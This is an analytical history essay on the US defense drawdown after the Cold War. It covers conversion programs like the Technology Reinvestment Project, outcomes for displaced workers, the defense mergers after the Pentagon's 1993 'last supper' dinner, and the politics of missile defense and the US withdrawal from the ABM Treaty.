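The Pentagon could close its own bases, but when it stopped buying from a private plant, the owners decided what happened to the site and its workers. Between 1987 and 1996, defense-related employment in private companies fell from 3.5 million to 2.1 million. Congress and President Clinton promised to help firms and workers move to civilian work. If that help had worked well, job losses would have been a weaker argument for keeping weapons programs.

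### The size of the cuts

As with the base closures, no treaty required these cuts. In January 1992, President George H. W. Bush planned to cut annual Pentagon spending from $340 billion in 1987 to $237 billion in 1997, in 1993 dollars. According to *Adjusting to the Drawdown* (1992), a report by the congressionally chartered Defense Conversion Commission, this was the mildest reduction in half a century. Defense spending would fall by an average of 0.26 percent of national economic output a year, compared with 1.43 percent after the Korean War. But spending on weapons and equipment would fall by 46 percent, much more than spending on pay or maintenance, so private manufacturers faced the largest losses.

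Job losses were heaviest in a few places. *A Just Transition?* (Powers and Markusen 1999) reports that the Los Angeles region lost 127,000 aerospace jobs between 1988 and 1994, 45 percent of its total. It also found that at nine large contractors, sales fell by 5.7 percent after inflation between 1989 and 1997, while employment fell by more than 11 percent. The paper attributes the larger fall in employment to mergers, cost-cutting and export deals that moved production to the buyers' countries. If this is right, smaller Pentagon orders explain only part of the job losses.

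### What the government offered

The Commission reported on December 31, 1992, and saw no extraordinary problem for the country as a whole. It estimated from simulations that defense cuts would slow economic growth by a quarter to half a percentage point a year for a few years. It wanted better coordinated help for workers and towns, and purchasing rules that made it easier for one factory to produce both military and civilian goods. It advised Congress to judge large new programs, such as high-speed trains, on their own merits and not as compensation for the cuts.

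Clinton was more ambitious. On March 11, 1993, he announced a five-year initiative of $19.6 billion, according to GAO's *Defense Conversion*. Within a year the estimate had risen to $21.6 billion, and the Pentagon's share from 42 percent to 59 percent. Powers and Markusen later counted just over $16.5 billion for 1993 to 1997. Some of the main items were:

| Program | Funding, 1993–1997 |
|---|---|
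| Research on technology with military and civilian uses, outside the Technology Reinvestment Project | More than $5 billion |
| Help for departing soldiers and the Pentagon's own civilian staff | $3.4 billion |
| Technology Reinvestment Project | $1.4 billion |
| Commerce Department grants for local economic development | $435 million |
| Retraining for laid-off workers from private defense companies | $159 million |

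The retraining money comes to about $114 for each of the 1.4 million private jobs lost since 1987. That is less than a hundredth of what federal agencies spent per civilian job lost at closing bases, although the spending on bases also covered airports and infrastructure. Laid-off defense workers could also use the Labor Department's general program for displaced workers, whose yearly budget reached $1.35 billion in 1998. White House officials had expected about $178 million a year from that program to reach defense workers, but Powers and Markusen think $20 million is more realistic.

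### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) paid for research on dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. Congress approved the project near the end of the Bush administration, which resisted it, and the Clinton administration launched it in early 1993. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) managed it with help from civilian agencies such as NASA.

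No company could apply to the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) alone. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that applicants formed teams of defense and commercial companies, universities and national laboratories. Reviewers judged the proposals on technical and economic grounds. Each team had to show that its technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money. It also had to pay at least half the cost, which gave it a reason to abandon ideas that were not working. On average, the partners contributed $1.33 for every dollar from the TRP, so a typical $7 million project would have received about $3 million from the program.

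One $11.5 million project aimed to make cheaper infrared sensors that worked without a cooling unit. Until then, the Army could afford infrared night vision only for equipment like tanks and helicopters. Firefighters could use the same sensors to see through smoke, and their orders would help bring the price down for ordinary soldiers.

The TRP's supporters wanted different things from it. Clinton called it "Operation Restore Jobs", but the officials in charge saw it as a way to get better and cheaper technology for the military. A union leader told Powers and Markusen that these officials had made clear that "this isn't about jobs". Unions tried and failed to get Congress to make job retention a criterion for choosing projects.

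Many members of Congress had the opposite complaint, that the projects did too little for defense. Cooper (1995), in *Technology Reinvestment Project*, testified for GAO about 11 projects chosen at random. Six were clearly aimed at military needs, and the other five served them indirectly. In one of the five, Hi-Shear Technology was turning explosive devices from the space and defense industries into tools for freeing people trapped in wrecked cars. The company developed two metal cutters and began selling them, but it chose a different technology for one of its products. Although the project looks like a success as defense conversion, ARPA cut its funding by $254,000 because the change did less to preserve the skills of military explosives makers.

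In September 1994 Congress required the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) to involve the armed services fully in choosing research areas and evaluating proposals. In April 1995 it required that their representatives form a majority on the selection panels and demanded a report on the military need for each new project. Funding fell from $472 million in 1993 to $195 million in 1996. A smaller program that adapted commercial technology for military use replaced the TRP at the start of fiscal year 1997. Critics had also argued that companies would have done the research anyway, and many recipients admitted that the grant had only sped up an investment they were already planning.

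### Why large contractors rarely converted

Contractors had tried civilian products before, with some well-known failures. In the 1970s Boeing's helicopter division built light rail cars for Boston and San Francisco, but the cars broke down often and Boeing left the business. Grumman, which made fighter planes, bought a bus manufacturer in 1978. Cracks soon appeared in the frames of its new buses, and New York took them off the streets.

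The habits that won weapons contracts hurt defense firms in civilian markets. During the Cold War, firms competed mainly on engineering, and the Pentagon paid high prices for small numbers of elaborate machines. A city buying buses, by contrast, wants them to be cheap and easy to repair. Like Soviet defense managers, American weapons makers had little experience of market research, commercial pricing or selling to the public.

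The Pentagon's accounting rules made conversion harder still. Suppose a plant had $10 million a year in overhead, such as rent and heating, and charged all of it to military contracts. If it began using a tenth of its capacity to develop a civilian product, government auditors could assign a tenth of the overhead to that product and pay the company $1 million less, perhaps years before the product earned anything. The Commission recommended reassigning overhead only after the product's first sale or after two years, whichever came sooner. Other rules had already led most companies to make similar military and civilian goods in separate facilities, at the taxpayers' expense.

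New products are risky for any company. One successful corporation outside the defense industry told the Commission that about 60 percent of its new products failed. Investors in defense companies could earn high returns without taking that risk. General Dynamics relied on defense for 90 percent of its sales in both 1989 and 1997. Over those years, its inflation-adjusted sales fell 67 percent and its workforce shrank 72 percent, yet its shares returned 29 percent a year, compared with 16 percent for the S&P 500.

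The military share of sales can also fall without conversion to civilian work, as it did under Soviet *konversiya*. Raytheon's military share fell from 54 to 36 percent between 1989 and 1997, but nearly all the change came from lost military work. The company's total sales shrank by 27 percent, so its civilian sales rose only from about $7.8 billion to $8.0 billion in 1992 dollars. By the same calculation, Textron's civilian sales grew by about a third. Purchases and sales of whole divisions affect all these figures.

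### Smaller suppliers and regions

The Hummer was one of the clearer successes. AM General already made the Humvee, a military truck, so it needed new customers more than a new product. With a Labor Department training grant, the company and the United Auto Workers improved production and helped bring a civilian version to market, which averted 400 planned layoffs in South Bend, Indiana.

Some smaller firms also found new buyers for what they already made. A furniture maker that had supplied the military began selling to prisons and libraries. On Long Island, a state program advised 12 defense firms and trained their workers. Six of the firms developed new commercial products, five found new customers, and the program reported 243 new jobs and 458 saved. In Connecticut, Chandler-Evans Control Systems found no market for its new fuel pump. But the project's training and reorganization raised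 sales of the company's other products, and the company recalled laid-off workers.

These results are encouraging but may overstate how much the programs helped. A Massachusetts training program accepted only firms that already had a plan for leaving defense work, and such firms might have done well without help. The job numbers are also small compared with the losses, with 701 jobs on Long Island against about 20,000 defense jobs lost there between 1988 and 1993.

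Regions that had already lost other industries were often better prepared for the defense cuts. Massachusetts had set up an agency in the mid-1980s to deal with factory closures, and it was already working with small manufacturers when the cuts came. California had less experience, and the Los Angeles area was divided among 80 cities that often competed with one another. Sixteen local training agencies there joined forces only in 1995. California was also losing jobs outside defense, and these made up nearly four in five of the jobs it had lost since 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 of 5 Jobs Lost Are Unrelated to Defense* (1992).

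### What happened to the workers

Powers and Markusen collected four follow-up studies of people who had lost defense or aerospace jobs.

| Workers | Time since layoff | Re-employed | Typical fall in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys, New Jersey | 1 year | 27% | 46% |
| McDonnell Douglas, St. Louis | 1 year | 45% | 44% |
| Defense workers in Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont | 18 months | 49% | 20–40% |
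| Union members at Lockheed Martin in Georgia and Boeing in Seattle | Not stated | 65% | 20% |

The Unisys figure makes the outcome look worse than it was, because half of that group was in retraining. The first and last studies were small, with 132 and 715 people. But all four studies found substantial pay cuts, and Powers and Markusen estimate that most displaced defense workers ended up earning less than before.

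In California's aerospace industry, engineers and workers over 55 had particular difficulty finding new jobs. Among those who lost their jobs in 1989, 41 percent of engineers and 42 percent of people over 55 were unemployed for at least 27 weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State’s Aerospace Industry*.

Retraining was often too short to prepare skilled workers for another skilled job. Courses typically lasted 9 to 12 weeks, and basic unemployment benefits ran out after 26 weeks. Advisers showed workers standard lists of growing occupations, which in Los Angeles included shop assistant, security guard and waiter. In southeastern Connecticut, the Electric Boat shipyard cut its production workforce from more than 8,000 to fewer than 2,000, and a nearby casino became the largest employer of those who left.

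Staff at a later Electric Boat program instead asked local employers what skills they needed and compared the answers with what shipyard workers could do. They found that many workers were well suited to the building trades and arranged for the state to certify them. Others took short courses in fiber optics or computer-controlled machining, which built on their experience with wiring and metal.

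### Planned conversion or general growth

Ann Markusen had argued for planned conversion since before Clinton took office, notably in *Dismantling the Cold War Economy*, written with Joel Yudken. The American Prospect places her among critics who saw the military economy mostly as a parasite on civilian needs. In her view, the government had drawn engineers and whole regions into weapons work, so it had a duty to help them out of it. She thought research grants would not be enough, because companies also needed buyers for their new products. The government had created early markets for aircraft by paying for airmail, and for computer chips by buying them for the military, and she argued that it could now do the same for clean energy and public transport.

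A retraining program in California failed for lack of buyers. The machinists' union won a federal grant to train laid-off aerospace workers for companies developing electric vehicles. Those companies were counting on new emissions rules to create demand. When the state delayed the rules, the market collapsed and the jobs disappeared. Markusen and Powers concluded that the government should have enforced the rules or subsidized the first purchases. A skeptic could reply that it is risky to train people for an industry that depends on a political promise.

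The other side argued that economic growth would move people and money to better uses than officials could. The Commission and OTA (1992), Congress's office for assessing technology, took this view, although both supported some government help. The Commission also warned that new technologies could take a decade or more to reach the market, far too long for someone who had just lost a job. But it thought that how the savings were used still mattered. In its simulations, investing the money instead of consuming it raised national output in 2001 by about 1 percent.

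Later events mostly favored the growth argument. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that by the end of the decade, displaced workers in California were finding new jobs in surprising numbers, often with higher pay. *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* found that laid-off aerospace workers in the state fared about the same as those from other durable-goods industries, and therefore questioned the case for special programs. Powers and Markusen accept this finding but conclude that all laid-off factory workers needed more help. The comparison can't settle whether they did, because it shows only how the two groups fared relative to each other.

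Planned conversion also never got a fair trial in the 1990s. The Technology Reinvestment Project spent only about $280 million on civilian technology over five years, and the government never bought the results in large quantities. Relying on economic growth was cheaper for the Treasury, but much of the cost fell on workers who took lower-paid jobs. None of these studies calculates the full cost of either approach.

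Conversion also had a political purpose. The Economic Policy Institute (1992) pointed out that resistance to cuts grew partly because military work was concentrated in certain places. Unions had long lobbied against canceling weapons, but in the early 1990s several joined peace groups in asking Washington to move the money into civilian projects. The alliance weakened when it became clear that most of the savings would go to reducing the budget deficit.

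## Defense mergers after the Pentagon dinner of 1993

Few large contractors moved into civilian work when orders fell in the 1990s. Many sold their defense businesses to a rival or bought a rival's, and the Pentagon encouraged these deals. The mergers eliminated spare factories and staff but left the Pentagon with far fewer companies to choose from. It is less clear whether the mergers made the surviving firms better able to resist the government.

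### The dinner

In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of 20 to 25 defense companies to dinner at the Pentagon without telling them why. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, sat next to Aspin and asked why they were there. In WBUR's *The last supper* (2023), Augustine recalls that Aspin told him he would find out in a few minutes and probably wouldn't like it.

After the meal, Aspin's deputy, William Perry, showed a chart of how many suppliers the Pentagon could afford for each of 16 kinds of equipment. As Augustine remembers it, the chart showed only one supplier in seven categories and two in another six. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998) reports that a 1993 Pentagon study found a need for two fighter makers instead of five, and one bomber maker instead of three.

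Perry and Aspin would not say which companies should survive. Augustine noticed that the other guests seemed to think the warning applied to everyone but themselves. The next day he told a reporter that the dinner had been a last supper, and it became known by that name.

*The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) notes that a Pentagon official had already told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. He said so with regret, whereas Perry encouraged the mergers. Soon after the dinner, Perry predicted that most parts of the market would shrink to a third of their mid-1980s size, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. He later said that the Pentagon expected companies to go out of business and would "stand by and watch it happen".

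The Pentagon took an active part in the mergers. Martin Marietta had agreed in November 1992 to buy General Electric's aerospace business, and antitrust officials were making the deal difficult. Augustine says he told Perry that if the Pentagon was serious about mergers, it had to get the rest of the government to go along. By his account, antitrust officials then became very supportive of defense mergers.

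### How a company claimed its restructuring costs

The Pentagon also helped pay for the reorganization that followed a merger. It had always paid its share when a single company closed plants or moved workers. The disputed cases involved flexibly priced contracts, whose final price depends on what the work costs. When a company took over such a contract from another firm, the Pentagon had not let it add the costs of combining the two businesses, reasoning that a change of owner alone should not make a contract more expensive.

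The Pentagon's acquisition chief changed this practice on July 21, 1993, at the industry's request. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997) explains that companies could now charge these costs if the reorganization was likely to save the Pentagon more than it cost. They still could not charge the legal and consulting fees for arranging the merger. If Augustine is right that the dinner took place in the fall, the new rule was already in force when Perry spoke.

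Suppose a merged company spends $100 million on closing a factory and moving its work, and does 55 percent of its business with the Pentagon, which was about the Pentagon's average share in the first mergers that GAO examined. The Pentagon would pay $55 million, usually over five years. If the closure saved $60 million a year, the Pentagon's share of the $300 million saved over five years would be $165 million, leaving it $110 million better off.

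If the closure saved only $30 million a year, the Pentagon would pay $55 million and save $82.5 million, which the 1993 rule allowed. In 1994 Congress also required a senior official to certify the projected savings, using audited figures. For mergers after September 1996, it required savings of at least twice the cost, or $110 million in this example. The claim would then fail unless the defense secretary found that the merger preserved a critical capability.

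### "Payoffs for layoffs"

Critics called the arrangement "payoffs for layoffs". Representative Bernie Sanders of Vermont revealed in 1996 that Lockheed Martin was seeking about $1.7 billion for plant closures involving the loss of about 12,000 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes Not to Pay Back Defense for Closures*. Sanders (1996) called the program "state-sponsored socialism" in *Payoffs for Layoffs Have to Stop*. Lockheed Martin's executives replied that the closures would save taxpayers money.

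Sanders's figure was much higher than the $406 million that the Pentagon, in its certification, expected to pay toward restructuring costs from the Lockheed and Martin Marietta merger. But the critics had good grounds for doubting that the money mainly helped workers. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reminded the Senate that John Deutch, as a senior Pentagon official, had justified the payments by pointing to relocation, retraining and severance. In the first five mergers that GAO examined, only about a tenth of the spending went to laid-off workers, and more than half went to moving or disposing of buildings and equipment. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998) later counted $115 million in spending linked to workforce reductions and about 18,000 eliminated jobs in seven mergers, or roughly $6,400 a job.

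Taxpayers for Common Sense objected to $16.2 million in executive bonuses connected with the Lockheed merger. Congress had banned public funding of such bonuses, but the group says Pentagon officials paid for them with money from before the ban.

The House voted overwhelmingly in June 1996 to stop the restructuring payments. Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large corporations, reported that the Senate killed the ban in September. The magazine blamed the defense lobby. The critics still won a limit in that year's budget law, which contained the rule that savings must be at least double the costs.

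GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) gives the Pentagon's estimates for seven mergers. The Pentagon expected to pay $856 million and save $4.1 billion between 1993 and 2000. Lockheed Martin accounted for about 70 percent of the expected net savings. By the end of 1997, the Pentagon had paid $315 million and believed it had saved $2.5 billion, or almost $8 for every dollar spent. That ratio is inflated because the Pentagon had paid only $50 million of its $406 million share for Lockheed Martin.

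Some of the savings would have come without a merger. Lockheed Martin credited its reorganization with eliminating 1,153 support jobs at its missile and space business in 1995, but Lockheed had already planned to cut 849 jobs there. GAO thought counting the planned cuts might have overstated the savings by $170 million. The company also claimed $489 million in savings from better business practices, some of which it had been planning anyway. Even with both amounts excluded, the merger's expected savings would be about five times its cost to the Pentagon.

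The effect on prices was much harder to find. Martin Marietta showed auditors that the Navy had paid $1,270,524 for each of 25 pieces of test equipment before the General Electric deal and $1,246,230 afterwards. The price fell about 2 percent, but workers also get faster at making a product over time, and neither the company nor GAO could separate that effect from the deal's.

The Pentagon also let companies keep some of the savings. On average, 21 months passed between the announcement of a merger and the use of lower rates in pricing contracts. In that time the Pentagon signed more than 600 fixed-price contracts or contract changes, worth $3.9 billion, and rarely included a clause that would let it reduce the price later. One howitzer contract with such a clause recovered $1.8 million of a $48.5 million price. If the other contracts had allowed similar reductions, the Pentagon would have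 saved about $145 million.

### From General Electric to Northrop Grumman

Korb (1996) reported in *Merger Mania* that defense mergers were worth about $300 million in 1991 and $14.2 billion in 1993, and expected the total to exceed $20 billion in 1996. Three larger companies absorbed many of those that had built missiles and bombers during the Cold War.

| Business | Cold War product | Route | Successor |
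|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Marietta | Sprint, Pershing II | Merged with Lockheed | Lockheed Martin |
| General Electric's aerospace business | Radar | Sold to Martin Marietta | Lockheed Martin |
| General Dynamics' missile operations | Cruise missiles | Sold to Hughes, whose defense business Raytheon then bought | Raytheon |
| Rockwell's aerospace and defense units | B-1 bomber | Sold in December 1996 | Boeing |
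| McDonnell Douglas | Spartan | Sold in a $14 billion deal announced in December 1996 | Boeing |

Northrop took over Grumman and Vought, and later Westinghouse's electronics business. On July 3, 1997, Lockheed Martin announced that it would buy the combined company, Northrop Grumman, for about $11 billion. The day before, Joel Klein, the new head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, had promised to "do what it takes" to preserve competition.

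On March 23, 1998, the Department of Justice sued to stop the merger of Lockheed and Northrop, the largest the government had ever challenged. The Pentagon supported the suit. In the department's *Press Conference Regarding the Proposed Lockheed-Northrop Merger* (1998), officials said that the two companies were the only suppliers of airborne early-warning radar. They also worried about vertical integration, where one company makes both a weapon and its parts. A company that builds both the aircraft and the radar may choose its own radar even when a rival's is better or cheaper, and it can refuse to sell its parts to competitors.

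Defense Secretary William Cohen insisted that only the market had changed, not the policy. Augustine compared the companies' position to driving past a sign that banned speeding but didn't give the limit. Lockheed Martin withdrew its bid that summer, as Government Executive's *The End of Merger Mania* (1998) reported.

The dinner's role in these mergers is disputed. Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, argues that most would have happened anyway, citing research by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield that reached the same conclusion. Brady and Greenfield built on work by Nayantara Hensel, who found that defense mergers followed mergers in the whole economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. The number of companies supplying important defense goods had also fallen by about two-thirds between 1982 and 1987, when the military budget was mostly growing.

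The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) gives the budget more weight as a cause of the mergers. It cites a study in which defense mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year during spending cuts and $4.5 billion a year when spending grew after September 11, 2001. But such averages can't separate the effect of the 1990s cuts from that of the decade's merger boom in other industries. The new payment rule probably mattered little, since Pentagon auditors found that only $18 million of the $179 million paid by September 1996 resulted from it. Perry's help with antitrust officials may have mattered more to the companies.

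### Fewer suppliers

The common summary of these years, that 51 prime contractors became 5, depends on which companies are counted. The Department of Defense's 2022 report uses these figures and names the five as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. In 1998, *Air & Space Forces Magazine* listed Litton instead of General Dynamics, and some of its 51 companies had been subcontractors. Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, showed a similar chart at the 1998 press conference and admitted that it left out General Dynamics and other survivors. A chart that lists only a few companies and those they absorbed will show a steep fall no matter how many others remain.

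Counts for each kind of weapon, also from the 2022 report, are more useful.

| Weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The report says that studies have found no strong link between consolidation and the prices of weapons programs. This is only mildly reassuring, because GAO could not isolate a merger's effect on price even for identical test equipment. In recent years the Pentagon has awarded 50 to 60 percent of its contract money through competition, but only 15 to 40 percent of the money for aircraft, ships and other major equipment. Mergers explain only part of that gap, because the company that built a weapon is often the only one that can upgrade it, and this was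 already true when there were more companies.

The mergers were meant partly to reduce capacity. Augustine said the merger that created Lockheed Martin had eliminated 14 million square feet of unneeded factory space, and that two full factories were more efficient than four half-full ones. He was right about peacetime, but half-full factories can increase production quickly in a war. In 1998 Gansler saw no need to pay for spare capacity to build ships and planes, since a war would probably end before they were finished. He made an exception for munitions and spare parts.

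By 2022 the Pentagon feared it had too little capacity for some products, including missiles and munitions, and three sources supplied 90 percent of its missiles. Mullins blames the lack of capacity mainly on decades of privatization and on manufacturers keeping few parts in stock. Between 1990 and 2001 the number of government ammunition facilities fell from 28 to 13, and the number run by contractors fell from 163 to 69.

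Perry later regretted part of the outcome, saying the country would have been better off with more, smaller firms. Inside Defense reports that he also advised later officials to be more explicit with industry than he had been. The government has since become stricter about mergers. In February 2022 Lockheed Martin dropped its plan to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake*.

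### Whether size brought political strength

A company that buys its rivals acquires their plants and employees, often in more states. It also has more reason to lobby for a weapon, because it shares the benefit with fewer competitors. In 1997 Lockheed Martin received 10 percent of the Pentagon's procurement money. The top five contractors together received over a quarter, about as much as the next 95.

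But merging creates no new jobs for senators to protect, and these mergers eliminated thousands. It can also reduce campaign donations, because federal law limits how much one company's PAC may give a candidate, and the PACs of a merged company share a single limit. Lobbying before and after the mergers is hard to compare because companies began regular reporting under the current disclosure law only in 1996, when much of the merging was over.

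The industry's successes and defeats do not show that its influence grew as its companies became larger. It won the new payment rule in 1993, before most of the mergers. In 1996 it kept the payments but had to accept a stricter test. In 1998 Lockheed Martin could not complete its biggest deal after the Pentagon objected, though it was the largest contractor.

Mullins dates the industry's political power, and its dependence on a single buyer, to the 1950s. In her account, that dependence deepened in the 1980s, when commercial orders shrank and companies such as Lockheed and Martin Marietta took on debt to fight off takeovers. In the mergers that followed, many companies with other businesses, including General Electric, Ford, Westinghouse and Texas Instruments, sold defense operations, often to companies that mainly made weapons. Boeing, which also made airliners, was an exception among the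 buyers.

A company with little civilian business has more to lose from a limit on weapons than General Electric had, but it is less able to defy the Pentagon. However, the Pentagon cannot easily punish one of its last two suppliers of strategic missiles. Mergers also gave the surviving companies a wider range of weapons, which made it easier to make up for the loss of one, as General Dynamics could rely on the Tomahawk after the INF Treaty. These companies would have less reason to fight a limit on a single missile than a limit on a whole field in which they expected to grow, such as missile defense.

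## The return of missile defense and the end of the ABM Treaty, 1983 to 2026

After the Army shut the North Dakota site in 1976, the United States had no working defense against long-range missiles for more than 25 years. The ABM Treaty still allowed research, which kept interest in missile defense alive. Conservative politicians, North Korean rockets and the end of the Soviet Union did more than contractors to turn that research back into a weapons program. By the end of 2025, more than 2,000 companies could compete for missile defense contracts.

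### Research that the treaty allowed

The ABM Treaty banned defenses of the whole country and the development and testing of ABM systems based in space, in the air, at sea or on vehicles. Companies and laboratories could still do research and test fixed, ground-based interceptors at agreed ranges. This distinction was practical because satellites can observe a test range but not work inside a laboratory. The treaty also didn't cover defenses against shorter-range missiles, such as Raytheon's Patriot system, which the Army used in the 1991 Gulf War.

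In June 1984 a new kind of Lockheed interceptor, developed in an Army program that the ABM Treaty permitted, destroyed a mock warhead above the Pacific by colliding with it. The earlier Spartan and Sprint interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not reliably hit a target directly, and those warheads had turned nearby residents against the missile sites. The new interceptor removed that objection, but it still had to distinguish real warheads from decoys.

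### Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His research program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

The idea came mostly from outside industry. The physicist Edward Teller was promoting an X-ray laser from Livermore, a government weapons laboratory. Daniel Graham, a retired general, had briefed Reagan in 1979 on interceptors in orbit. In 1981 he founded the group High Frontier to campaign for them, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave it research space. In early 1983 the Joint Chiefs discussed with Reagan the reasons for moving some money from offensive to defensive weapons. No contractor is known to have played a comparable part in the decision.

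Companies took missile defense work once it existed, although some awards were small, like the one Martin Marietta won in 1987. Boeing began work on space-based interceptors at about the same time. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) reports that 1987 technology would have given such an interceptor an added speed of about 1 kilometer per second, while most plans assumed 6 kilometers per second.

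Some of the research weakened the case for SDI. The Pentagon office in charge asked the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, to review its lasers and particle beams. The society reported in 1987 that all of them needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before they could be seriously considered for missile defense. Congress then cut the budget, and the program turned to Brilliant Pebbles, small orbiting interceptors with their own sensors. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush approved a reduced plan to stop up to 200 warheads, which lowered the expected ten-year cost from $53 billion to $41 billion. In 1993 the Clinton administration moved most of the effort to defenses against shorter-range missiles. By then the companies had worked on SDI contracts for a decade without deploying anything the treaty banned.

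### The 1985 attempt to reinterpret the treaty

Engineers would eventually have to test SDI's weapons in space, which the treaty forbade. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty. Under a statement attached to the text, the two sides would discuss limits if either created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the ban on space-based systems therefore covered only the technology of 1972. On this interpretation, the United States could develop and test lasers in space and would need Soviet agreement only to deploy them.

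Allied governments and many senators objected to the new, looser reading of the treaty. Reagan maintained that it was legally correct but agreed to keep to the old one in practice. Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia reviewed the records and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had consented to the old reading in 1972. Congress then enforced the old reading by refusing to pay for tests that would violate it, which it could do because SDI depended on yearly budget votes. The looser reading would have opened a large area of work to contractors, but the main participants in the dispute were lawyers, officials and senators.

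### From the 1994 election to the National Missile Defense Act

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, some Republicans began to argue that the ABM Treaty had lapsed because one of its two parties no longer existed. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton treated Russia as the Soviet Union's successor and kept to the treaty.

In 1994 Republicans won a majority in the House after campaigning on a joint program, the Contract with America, that included a promise of missile defense. In 1996 Congress passed a law that restricted Clinton's power to modify the treaty. The next year, American and Russian negotiators agreed on how to distinguish defenses against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty permitted, from the defenses it banned. Clinton never sent the agreement to the Senate, because he feared that Jesse Helms, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would stall or defeat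 it. The two-thirds rule therefore also helped the treaty's opponents, who could not yet end the treaty but could stop a president from updating it.

Boeing became lead contractor for a national missile defense system in 1998, before Clinton had decided whether to deploy one. That July a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, concluded that North Korea or Iran could develop a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, perhaps with little warning. On August 31 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

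In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for the National Missile Defense Act, which made it national policy to deploy an effective defense against a limited attack as soon as the technology allowed. Thirty years earlier the Senate had split 50–50 over Safeguard. Donations are a poor explanation for such a large change, since Jarvis could not detect their effect on floor votes in those years. The act was easy to support because it ordered no interceptors and endorsed further negotiated cuts in Russian nuclear forces.

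### Contractors' money and the Center for Security Policy

Contractors helped pay for the campaign. Frank Gaffney left Reagan's Pentagon in 1988 and founded the Center for Security Policy, which brought together think tanks, members of Congress and companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to press for missile defense. According to Hartung's *The Arms Lobby*, an article for The Nation about the nuclear accord Bush and Putin signed in 2002, the center had received more than $3 million in corporate donations since its founding. Lockheed Martin and Boeing were among the major donors.

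The $3 million averaged a little more than $200,000 a year over about fourteen years, and not all of it came from weapons makers. That amount would have been trivial for companies hoping to share in a program worth tens of billions of dollars. But the money probably didn't create the center's position, because Gaffney was committed to missile defense before he had donors.

Charles Kupperman's career also makes it hard to tell whether a company was directing its advocates. He argued against SALT II for the Committee on the Present Danger long before he worked for Lockheed Martin. In 2002 he was the company's vice president for missile defense programs and sat on the boards of both Gaffney's center and the National Institute for Public Policy, another think tank that worked on nuclear weapons. Lockheed Martin may have valued him partly for views he already held.

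Hartung's stronger evidence concerns appointments. He counts 22 people associated with the center in George W. Bush's administration, along with 32 former executives, consultants or major shareholders of weapons makers, eight of them with ties to Lockheed Martin. At the center's dinner in November 2001, Rumsfeld, again defense secretary, joked that he had thought of calling a staff meeting. Hartung concludes that the nuclear weapons industry hardly needed to lobby because "to a significant degree, they are the Bush Administration". Hartung is a longtime critic of the industry, and his conclusion goes too far because his count treats consultants and shareholders like executives. He also shows that a report by the National Institute for Public Policy served as a model for Bush's review of nuclear forces, but that doesn't mean the institute determined what happened to the ABM Treaty.

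### Why Bush left the treaty

Bush gave notice in December 2001, less than eleven months after taking office, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, as the treaty required. He was able to withdraw without a Senate vote, although joining the treaty had required the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Sympathetic officials were therefore more useful than votes in Congress to companies that wanted the treaty to end.

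The timing suggests that contractors were not the main cause of the US withdrawal from the treaty. They had also wanted missile defense work under George H. W. Bush and Clinton, who both stayed in the treaty, and their interests hardly changed when George W. Bush took office in 2001.

An American missile defense that hundreds of Soviet warheads and decoys would overwhelm might still stop a few primitive missiles from North Korea. This explains why so many Democrats accepted a limited defense. It does less to explain why the United States left the treaty, because Washington and Moscow could have amended it, as they had in 1974. Russia had rejected the changes Clinton proposed in 2000, but Bush's officials also saw the treaty itself as a relic of the Cold War. Ideology best explains why they preferred leaving to more bargaining.

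The end of the Soviet Union made leaving the ABM Treaty seem less risky. The earlier fear was that missile defenses would lead Moscow to build more missiles, but in 2001 Russia could barely afford the ones it had. Putin said the withdrawal posed no immediate danger, and three weeks before it took effect he signed a new treaty reducing deployed warheads. The day after the withdrawal, Russia renounced START II, a long-range weapons treaty that had never entered into force. In 2018, however, Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

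Contractors funded opponents of the ABM Treaty and supplied some of the officials who served under Bush. But the evidence suggests that they supported a cause led by others rather than directed the policy themselves.

### Whether a ban on research would have held

Bush could start building in Alaska so quickly because the research had never stopped. By 2002 the Pentagon had a lead contractor, an interceptor designed to destroy warheads by colliding with them, and years of test results. Without these, he would have left the treaty with no system ready to build. Funding research on a banned weapon shortens the time between a political change and deployment.

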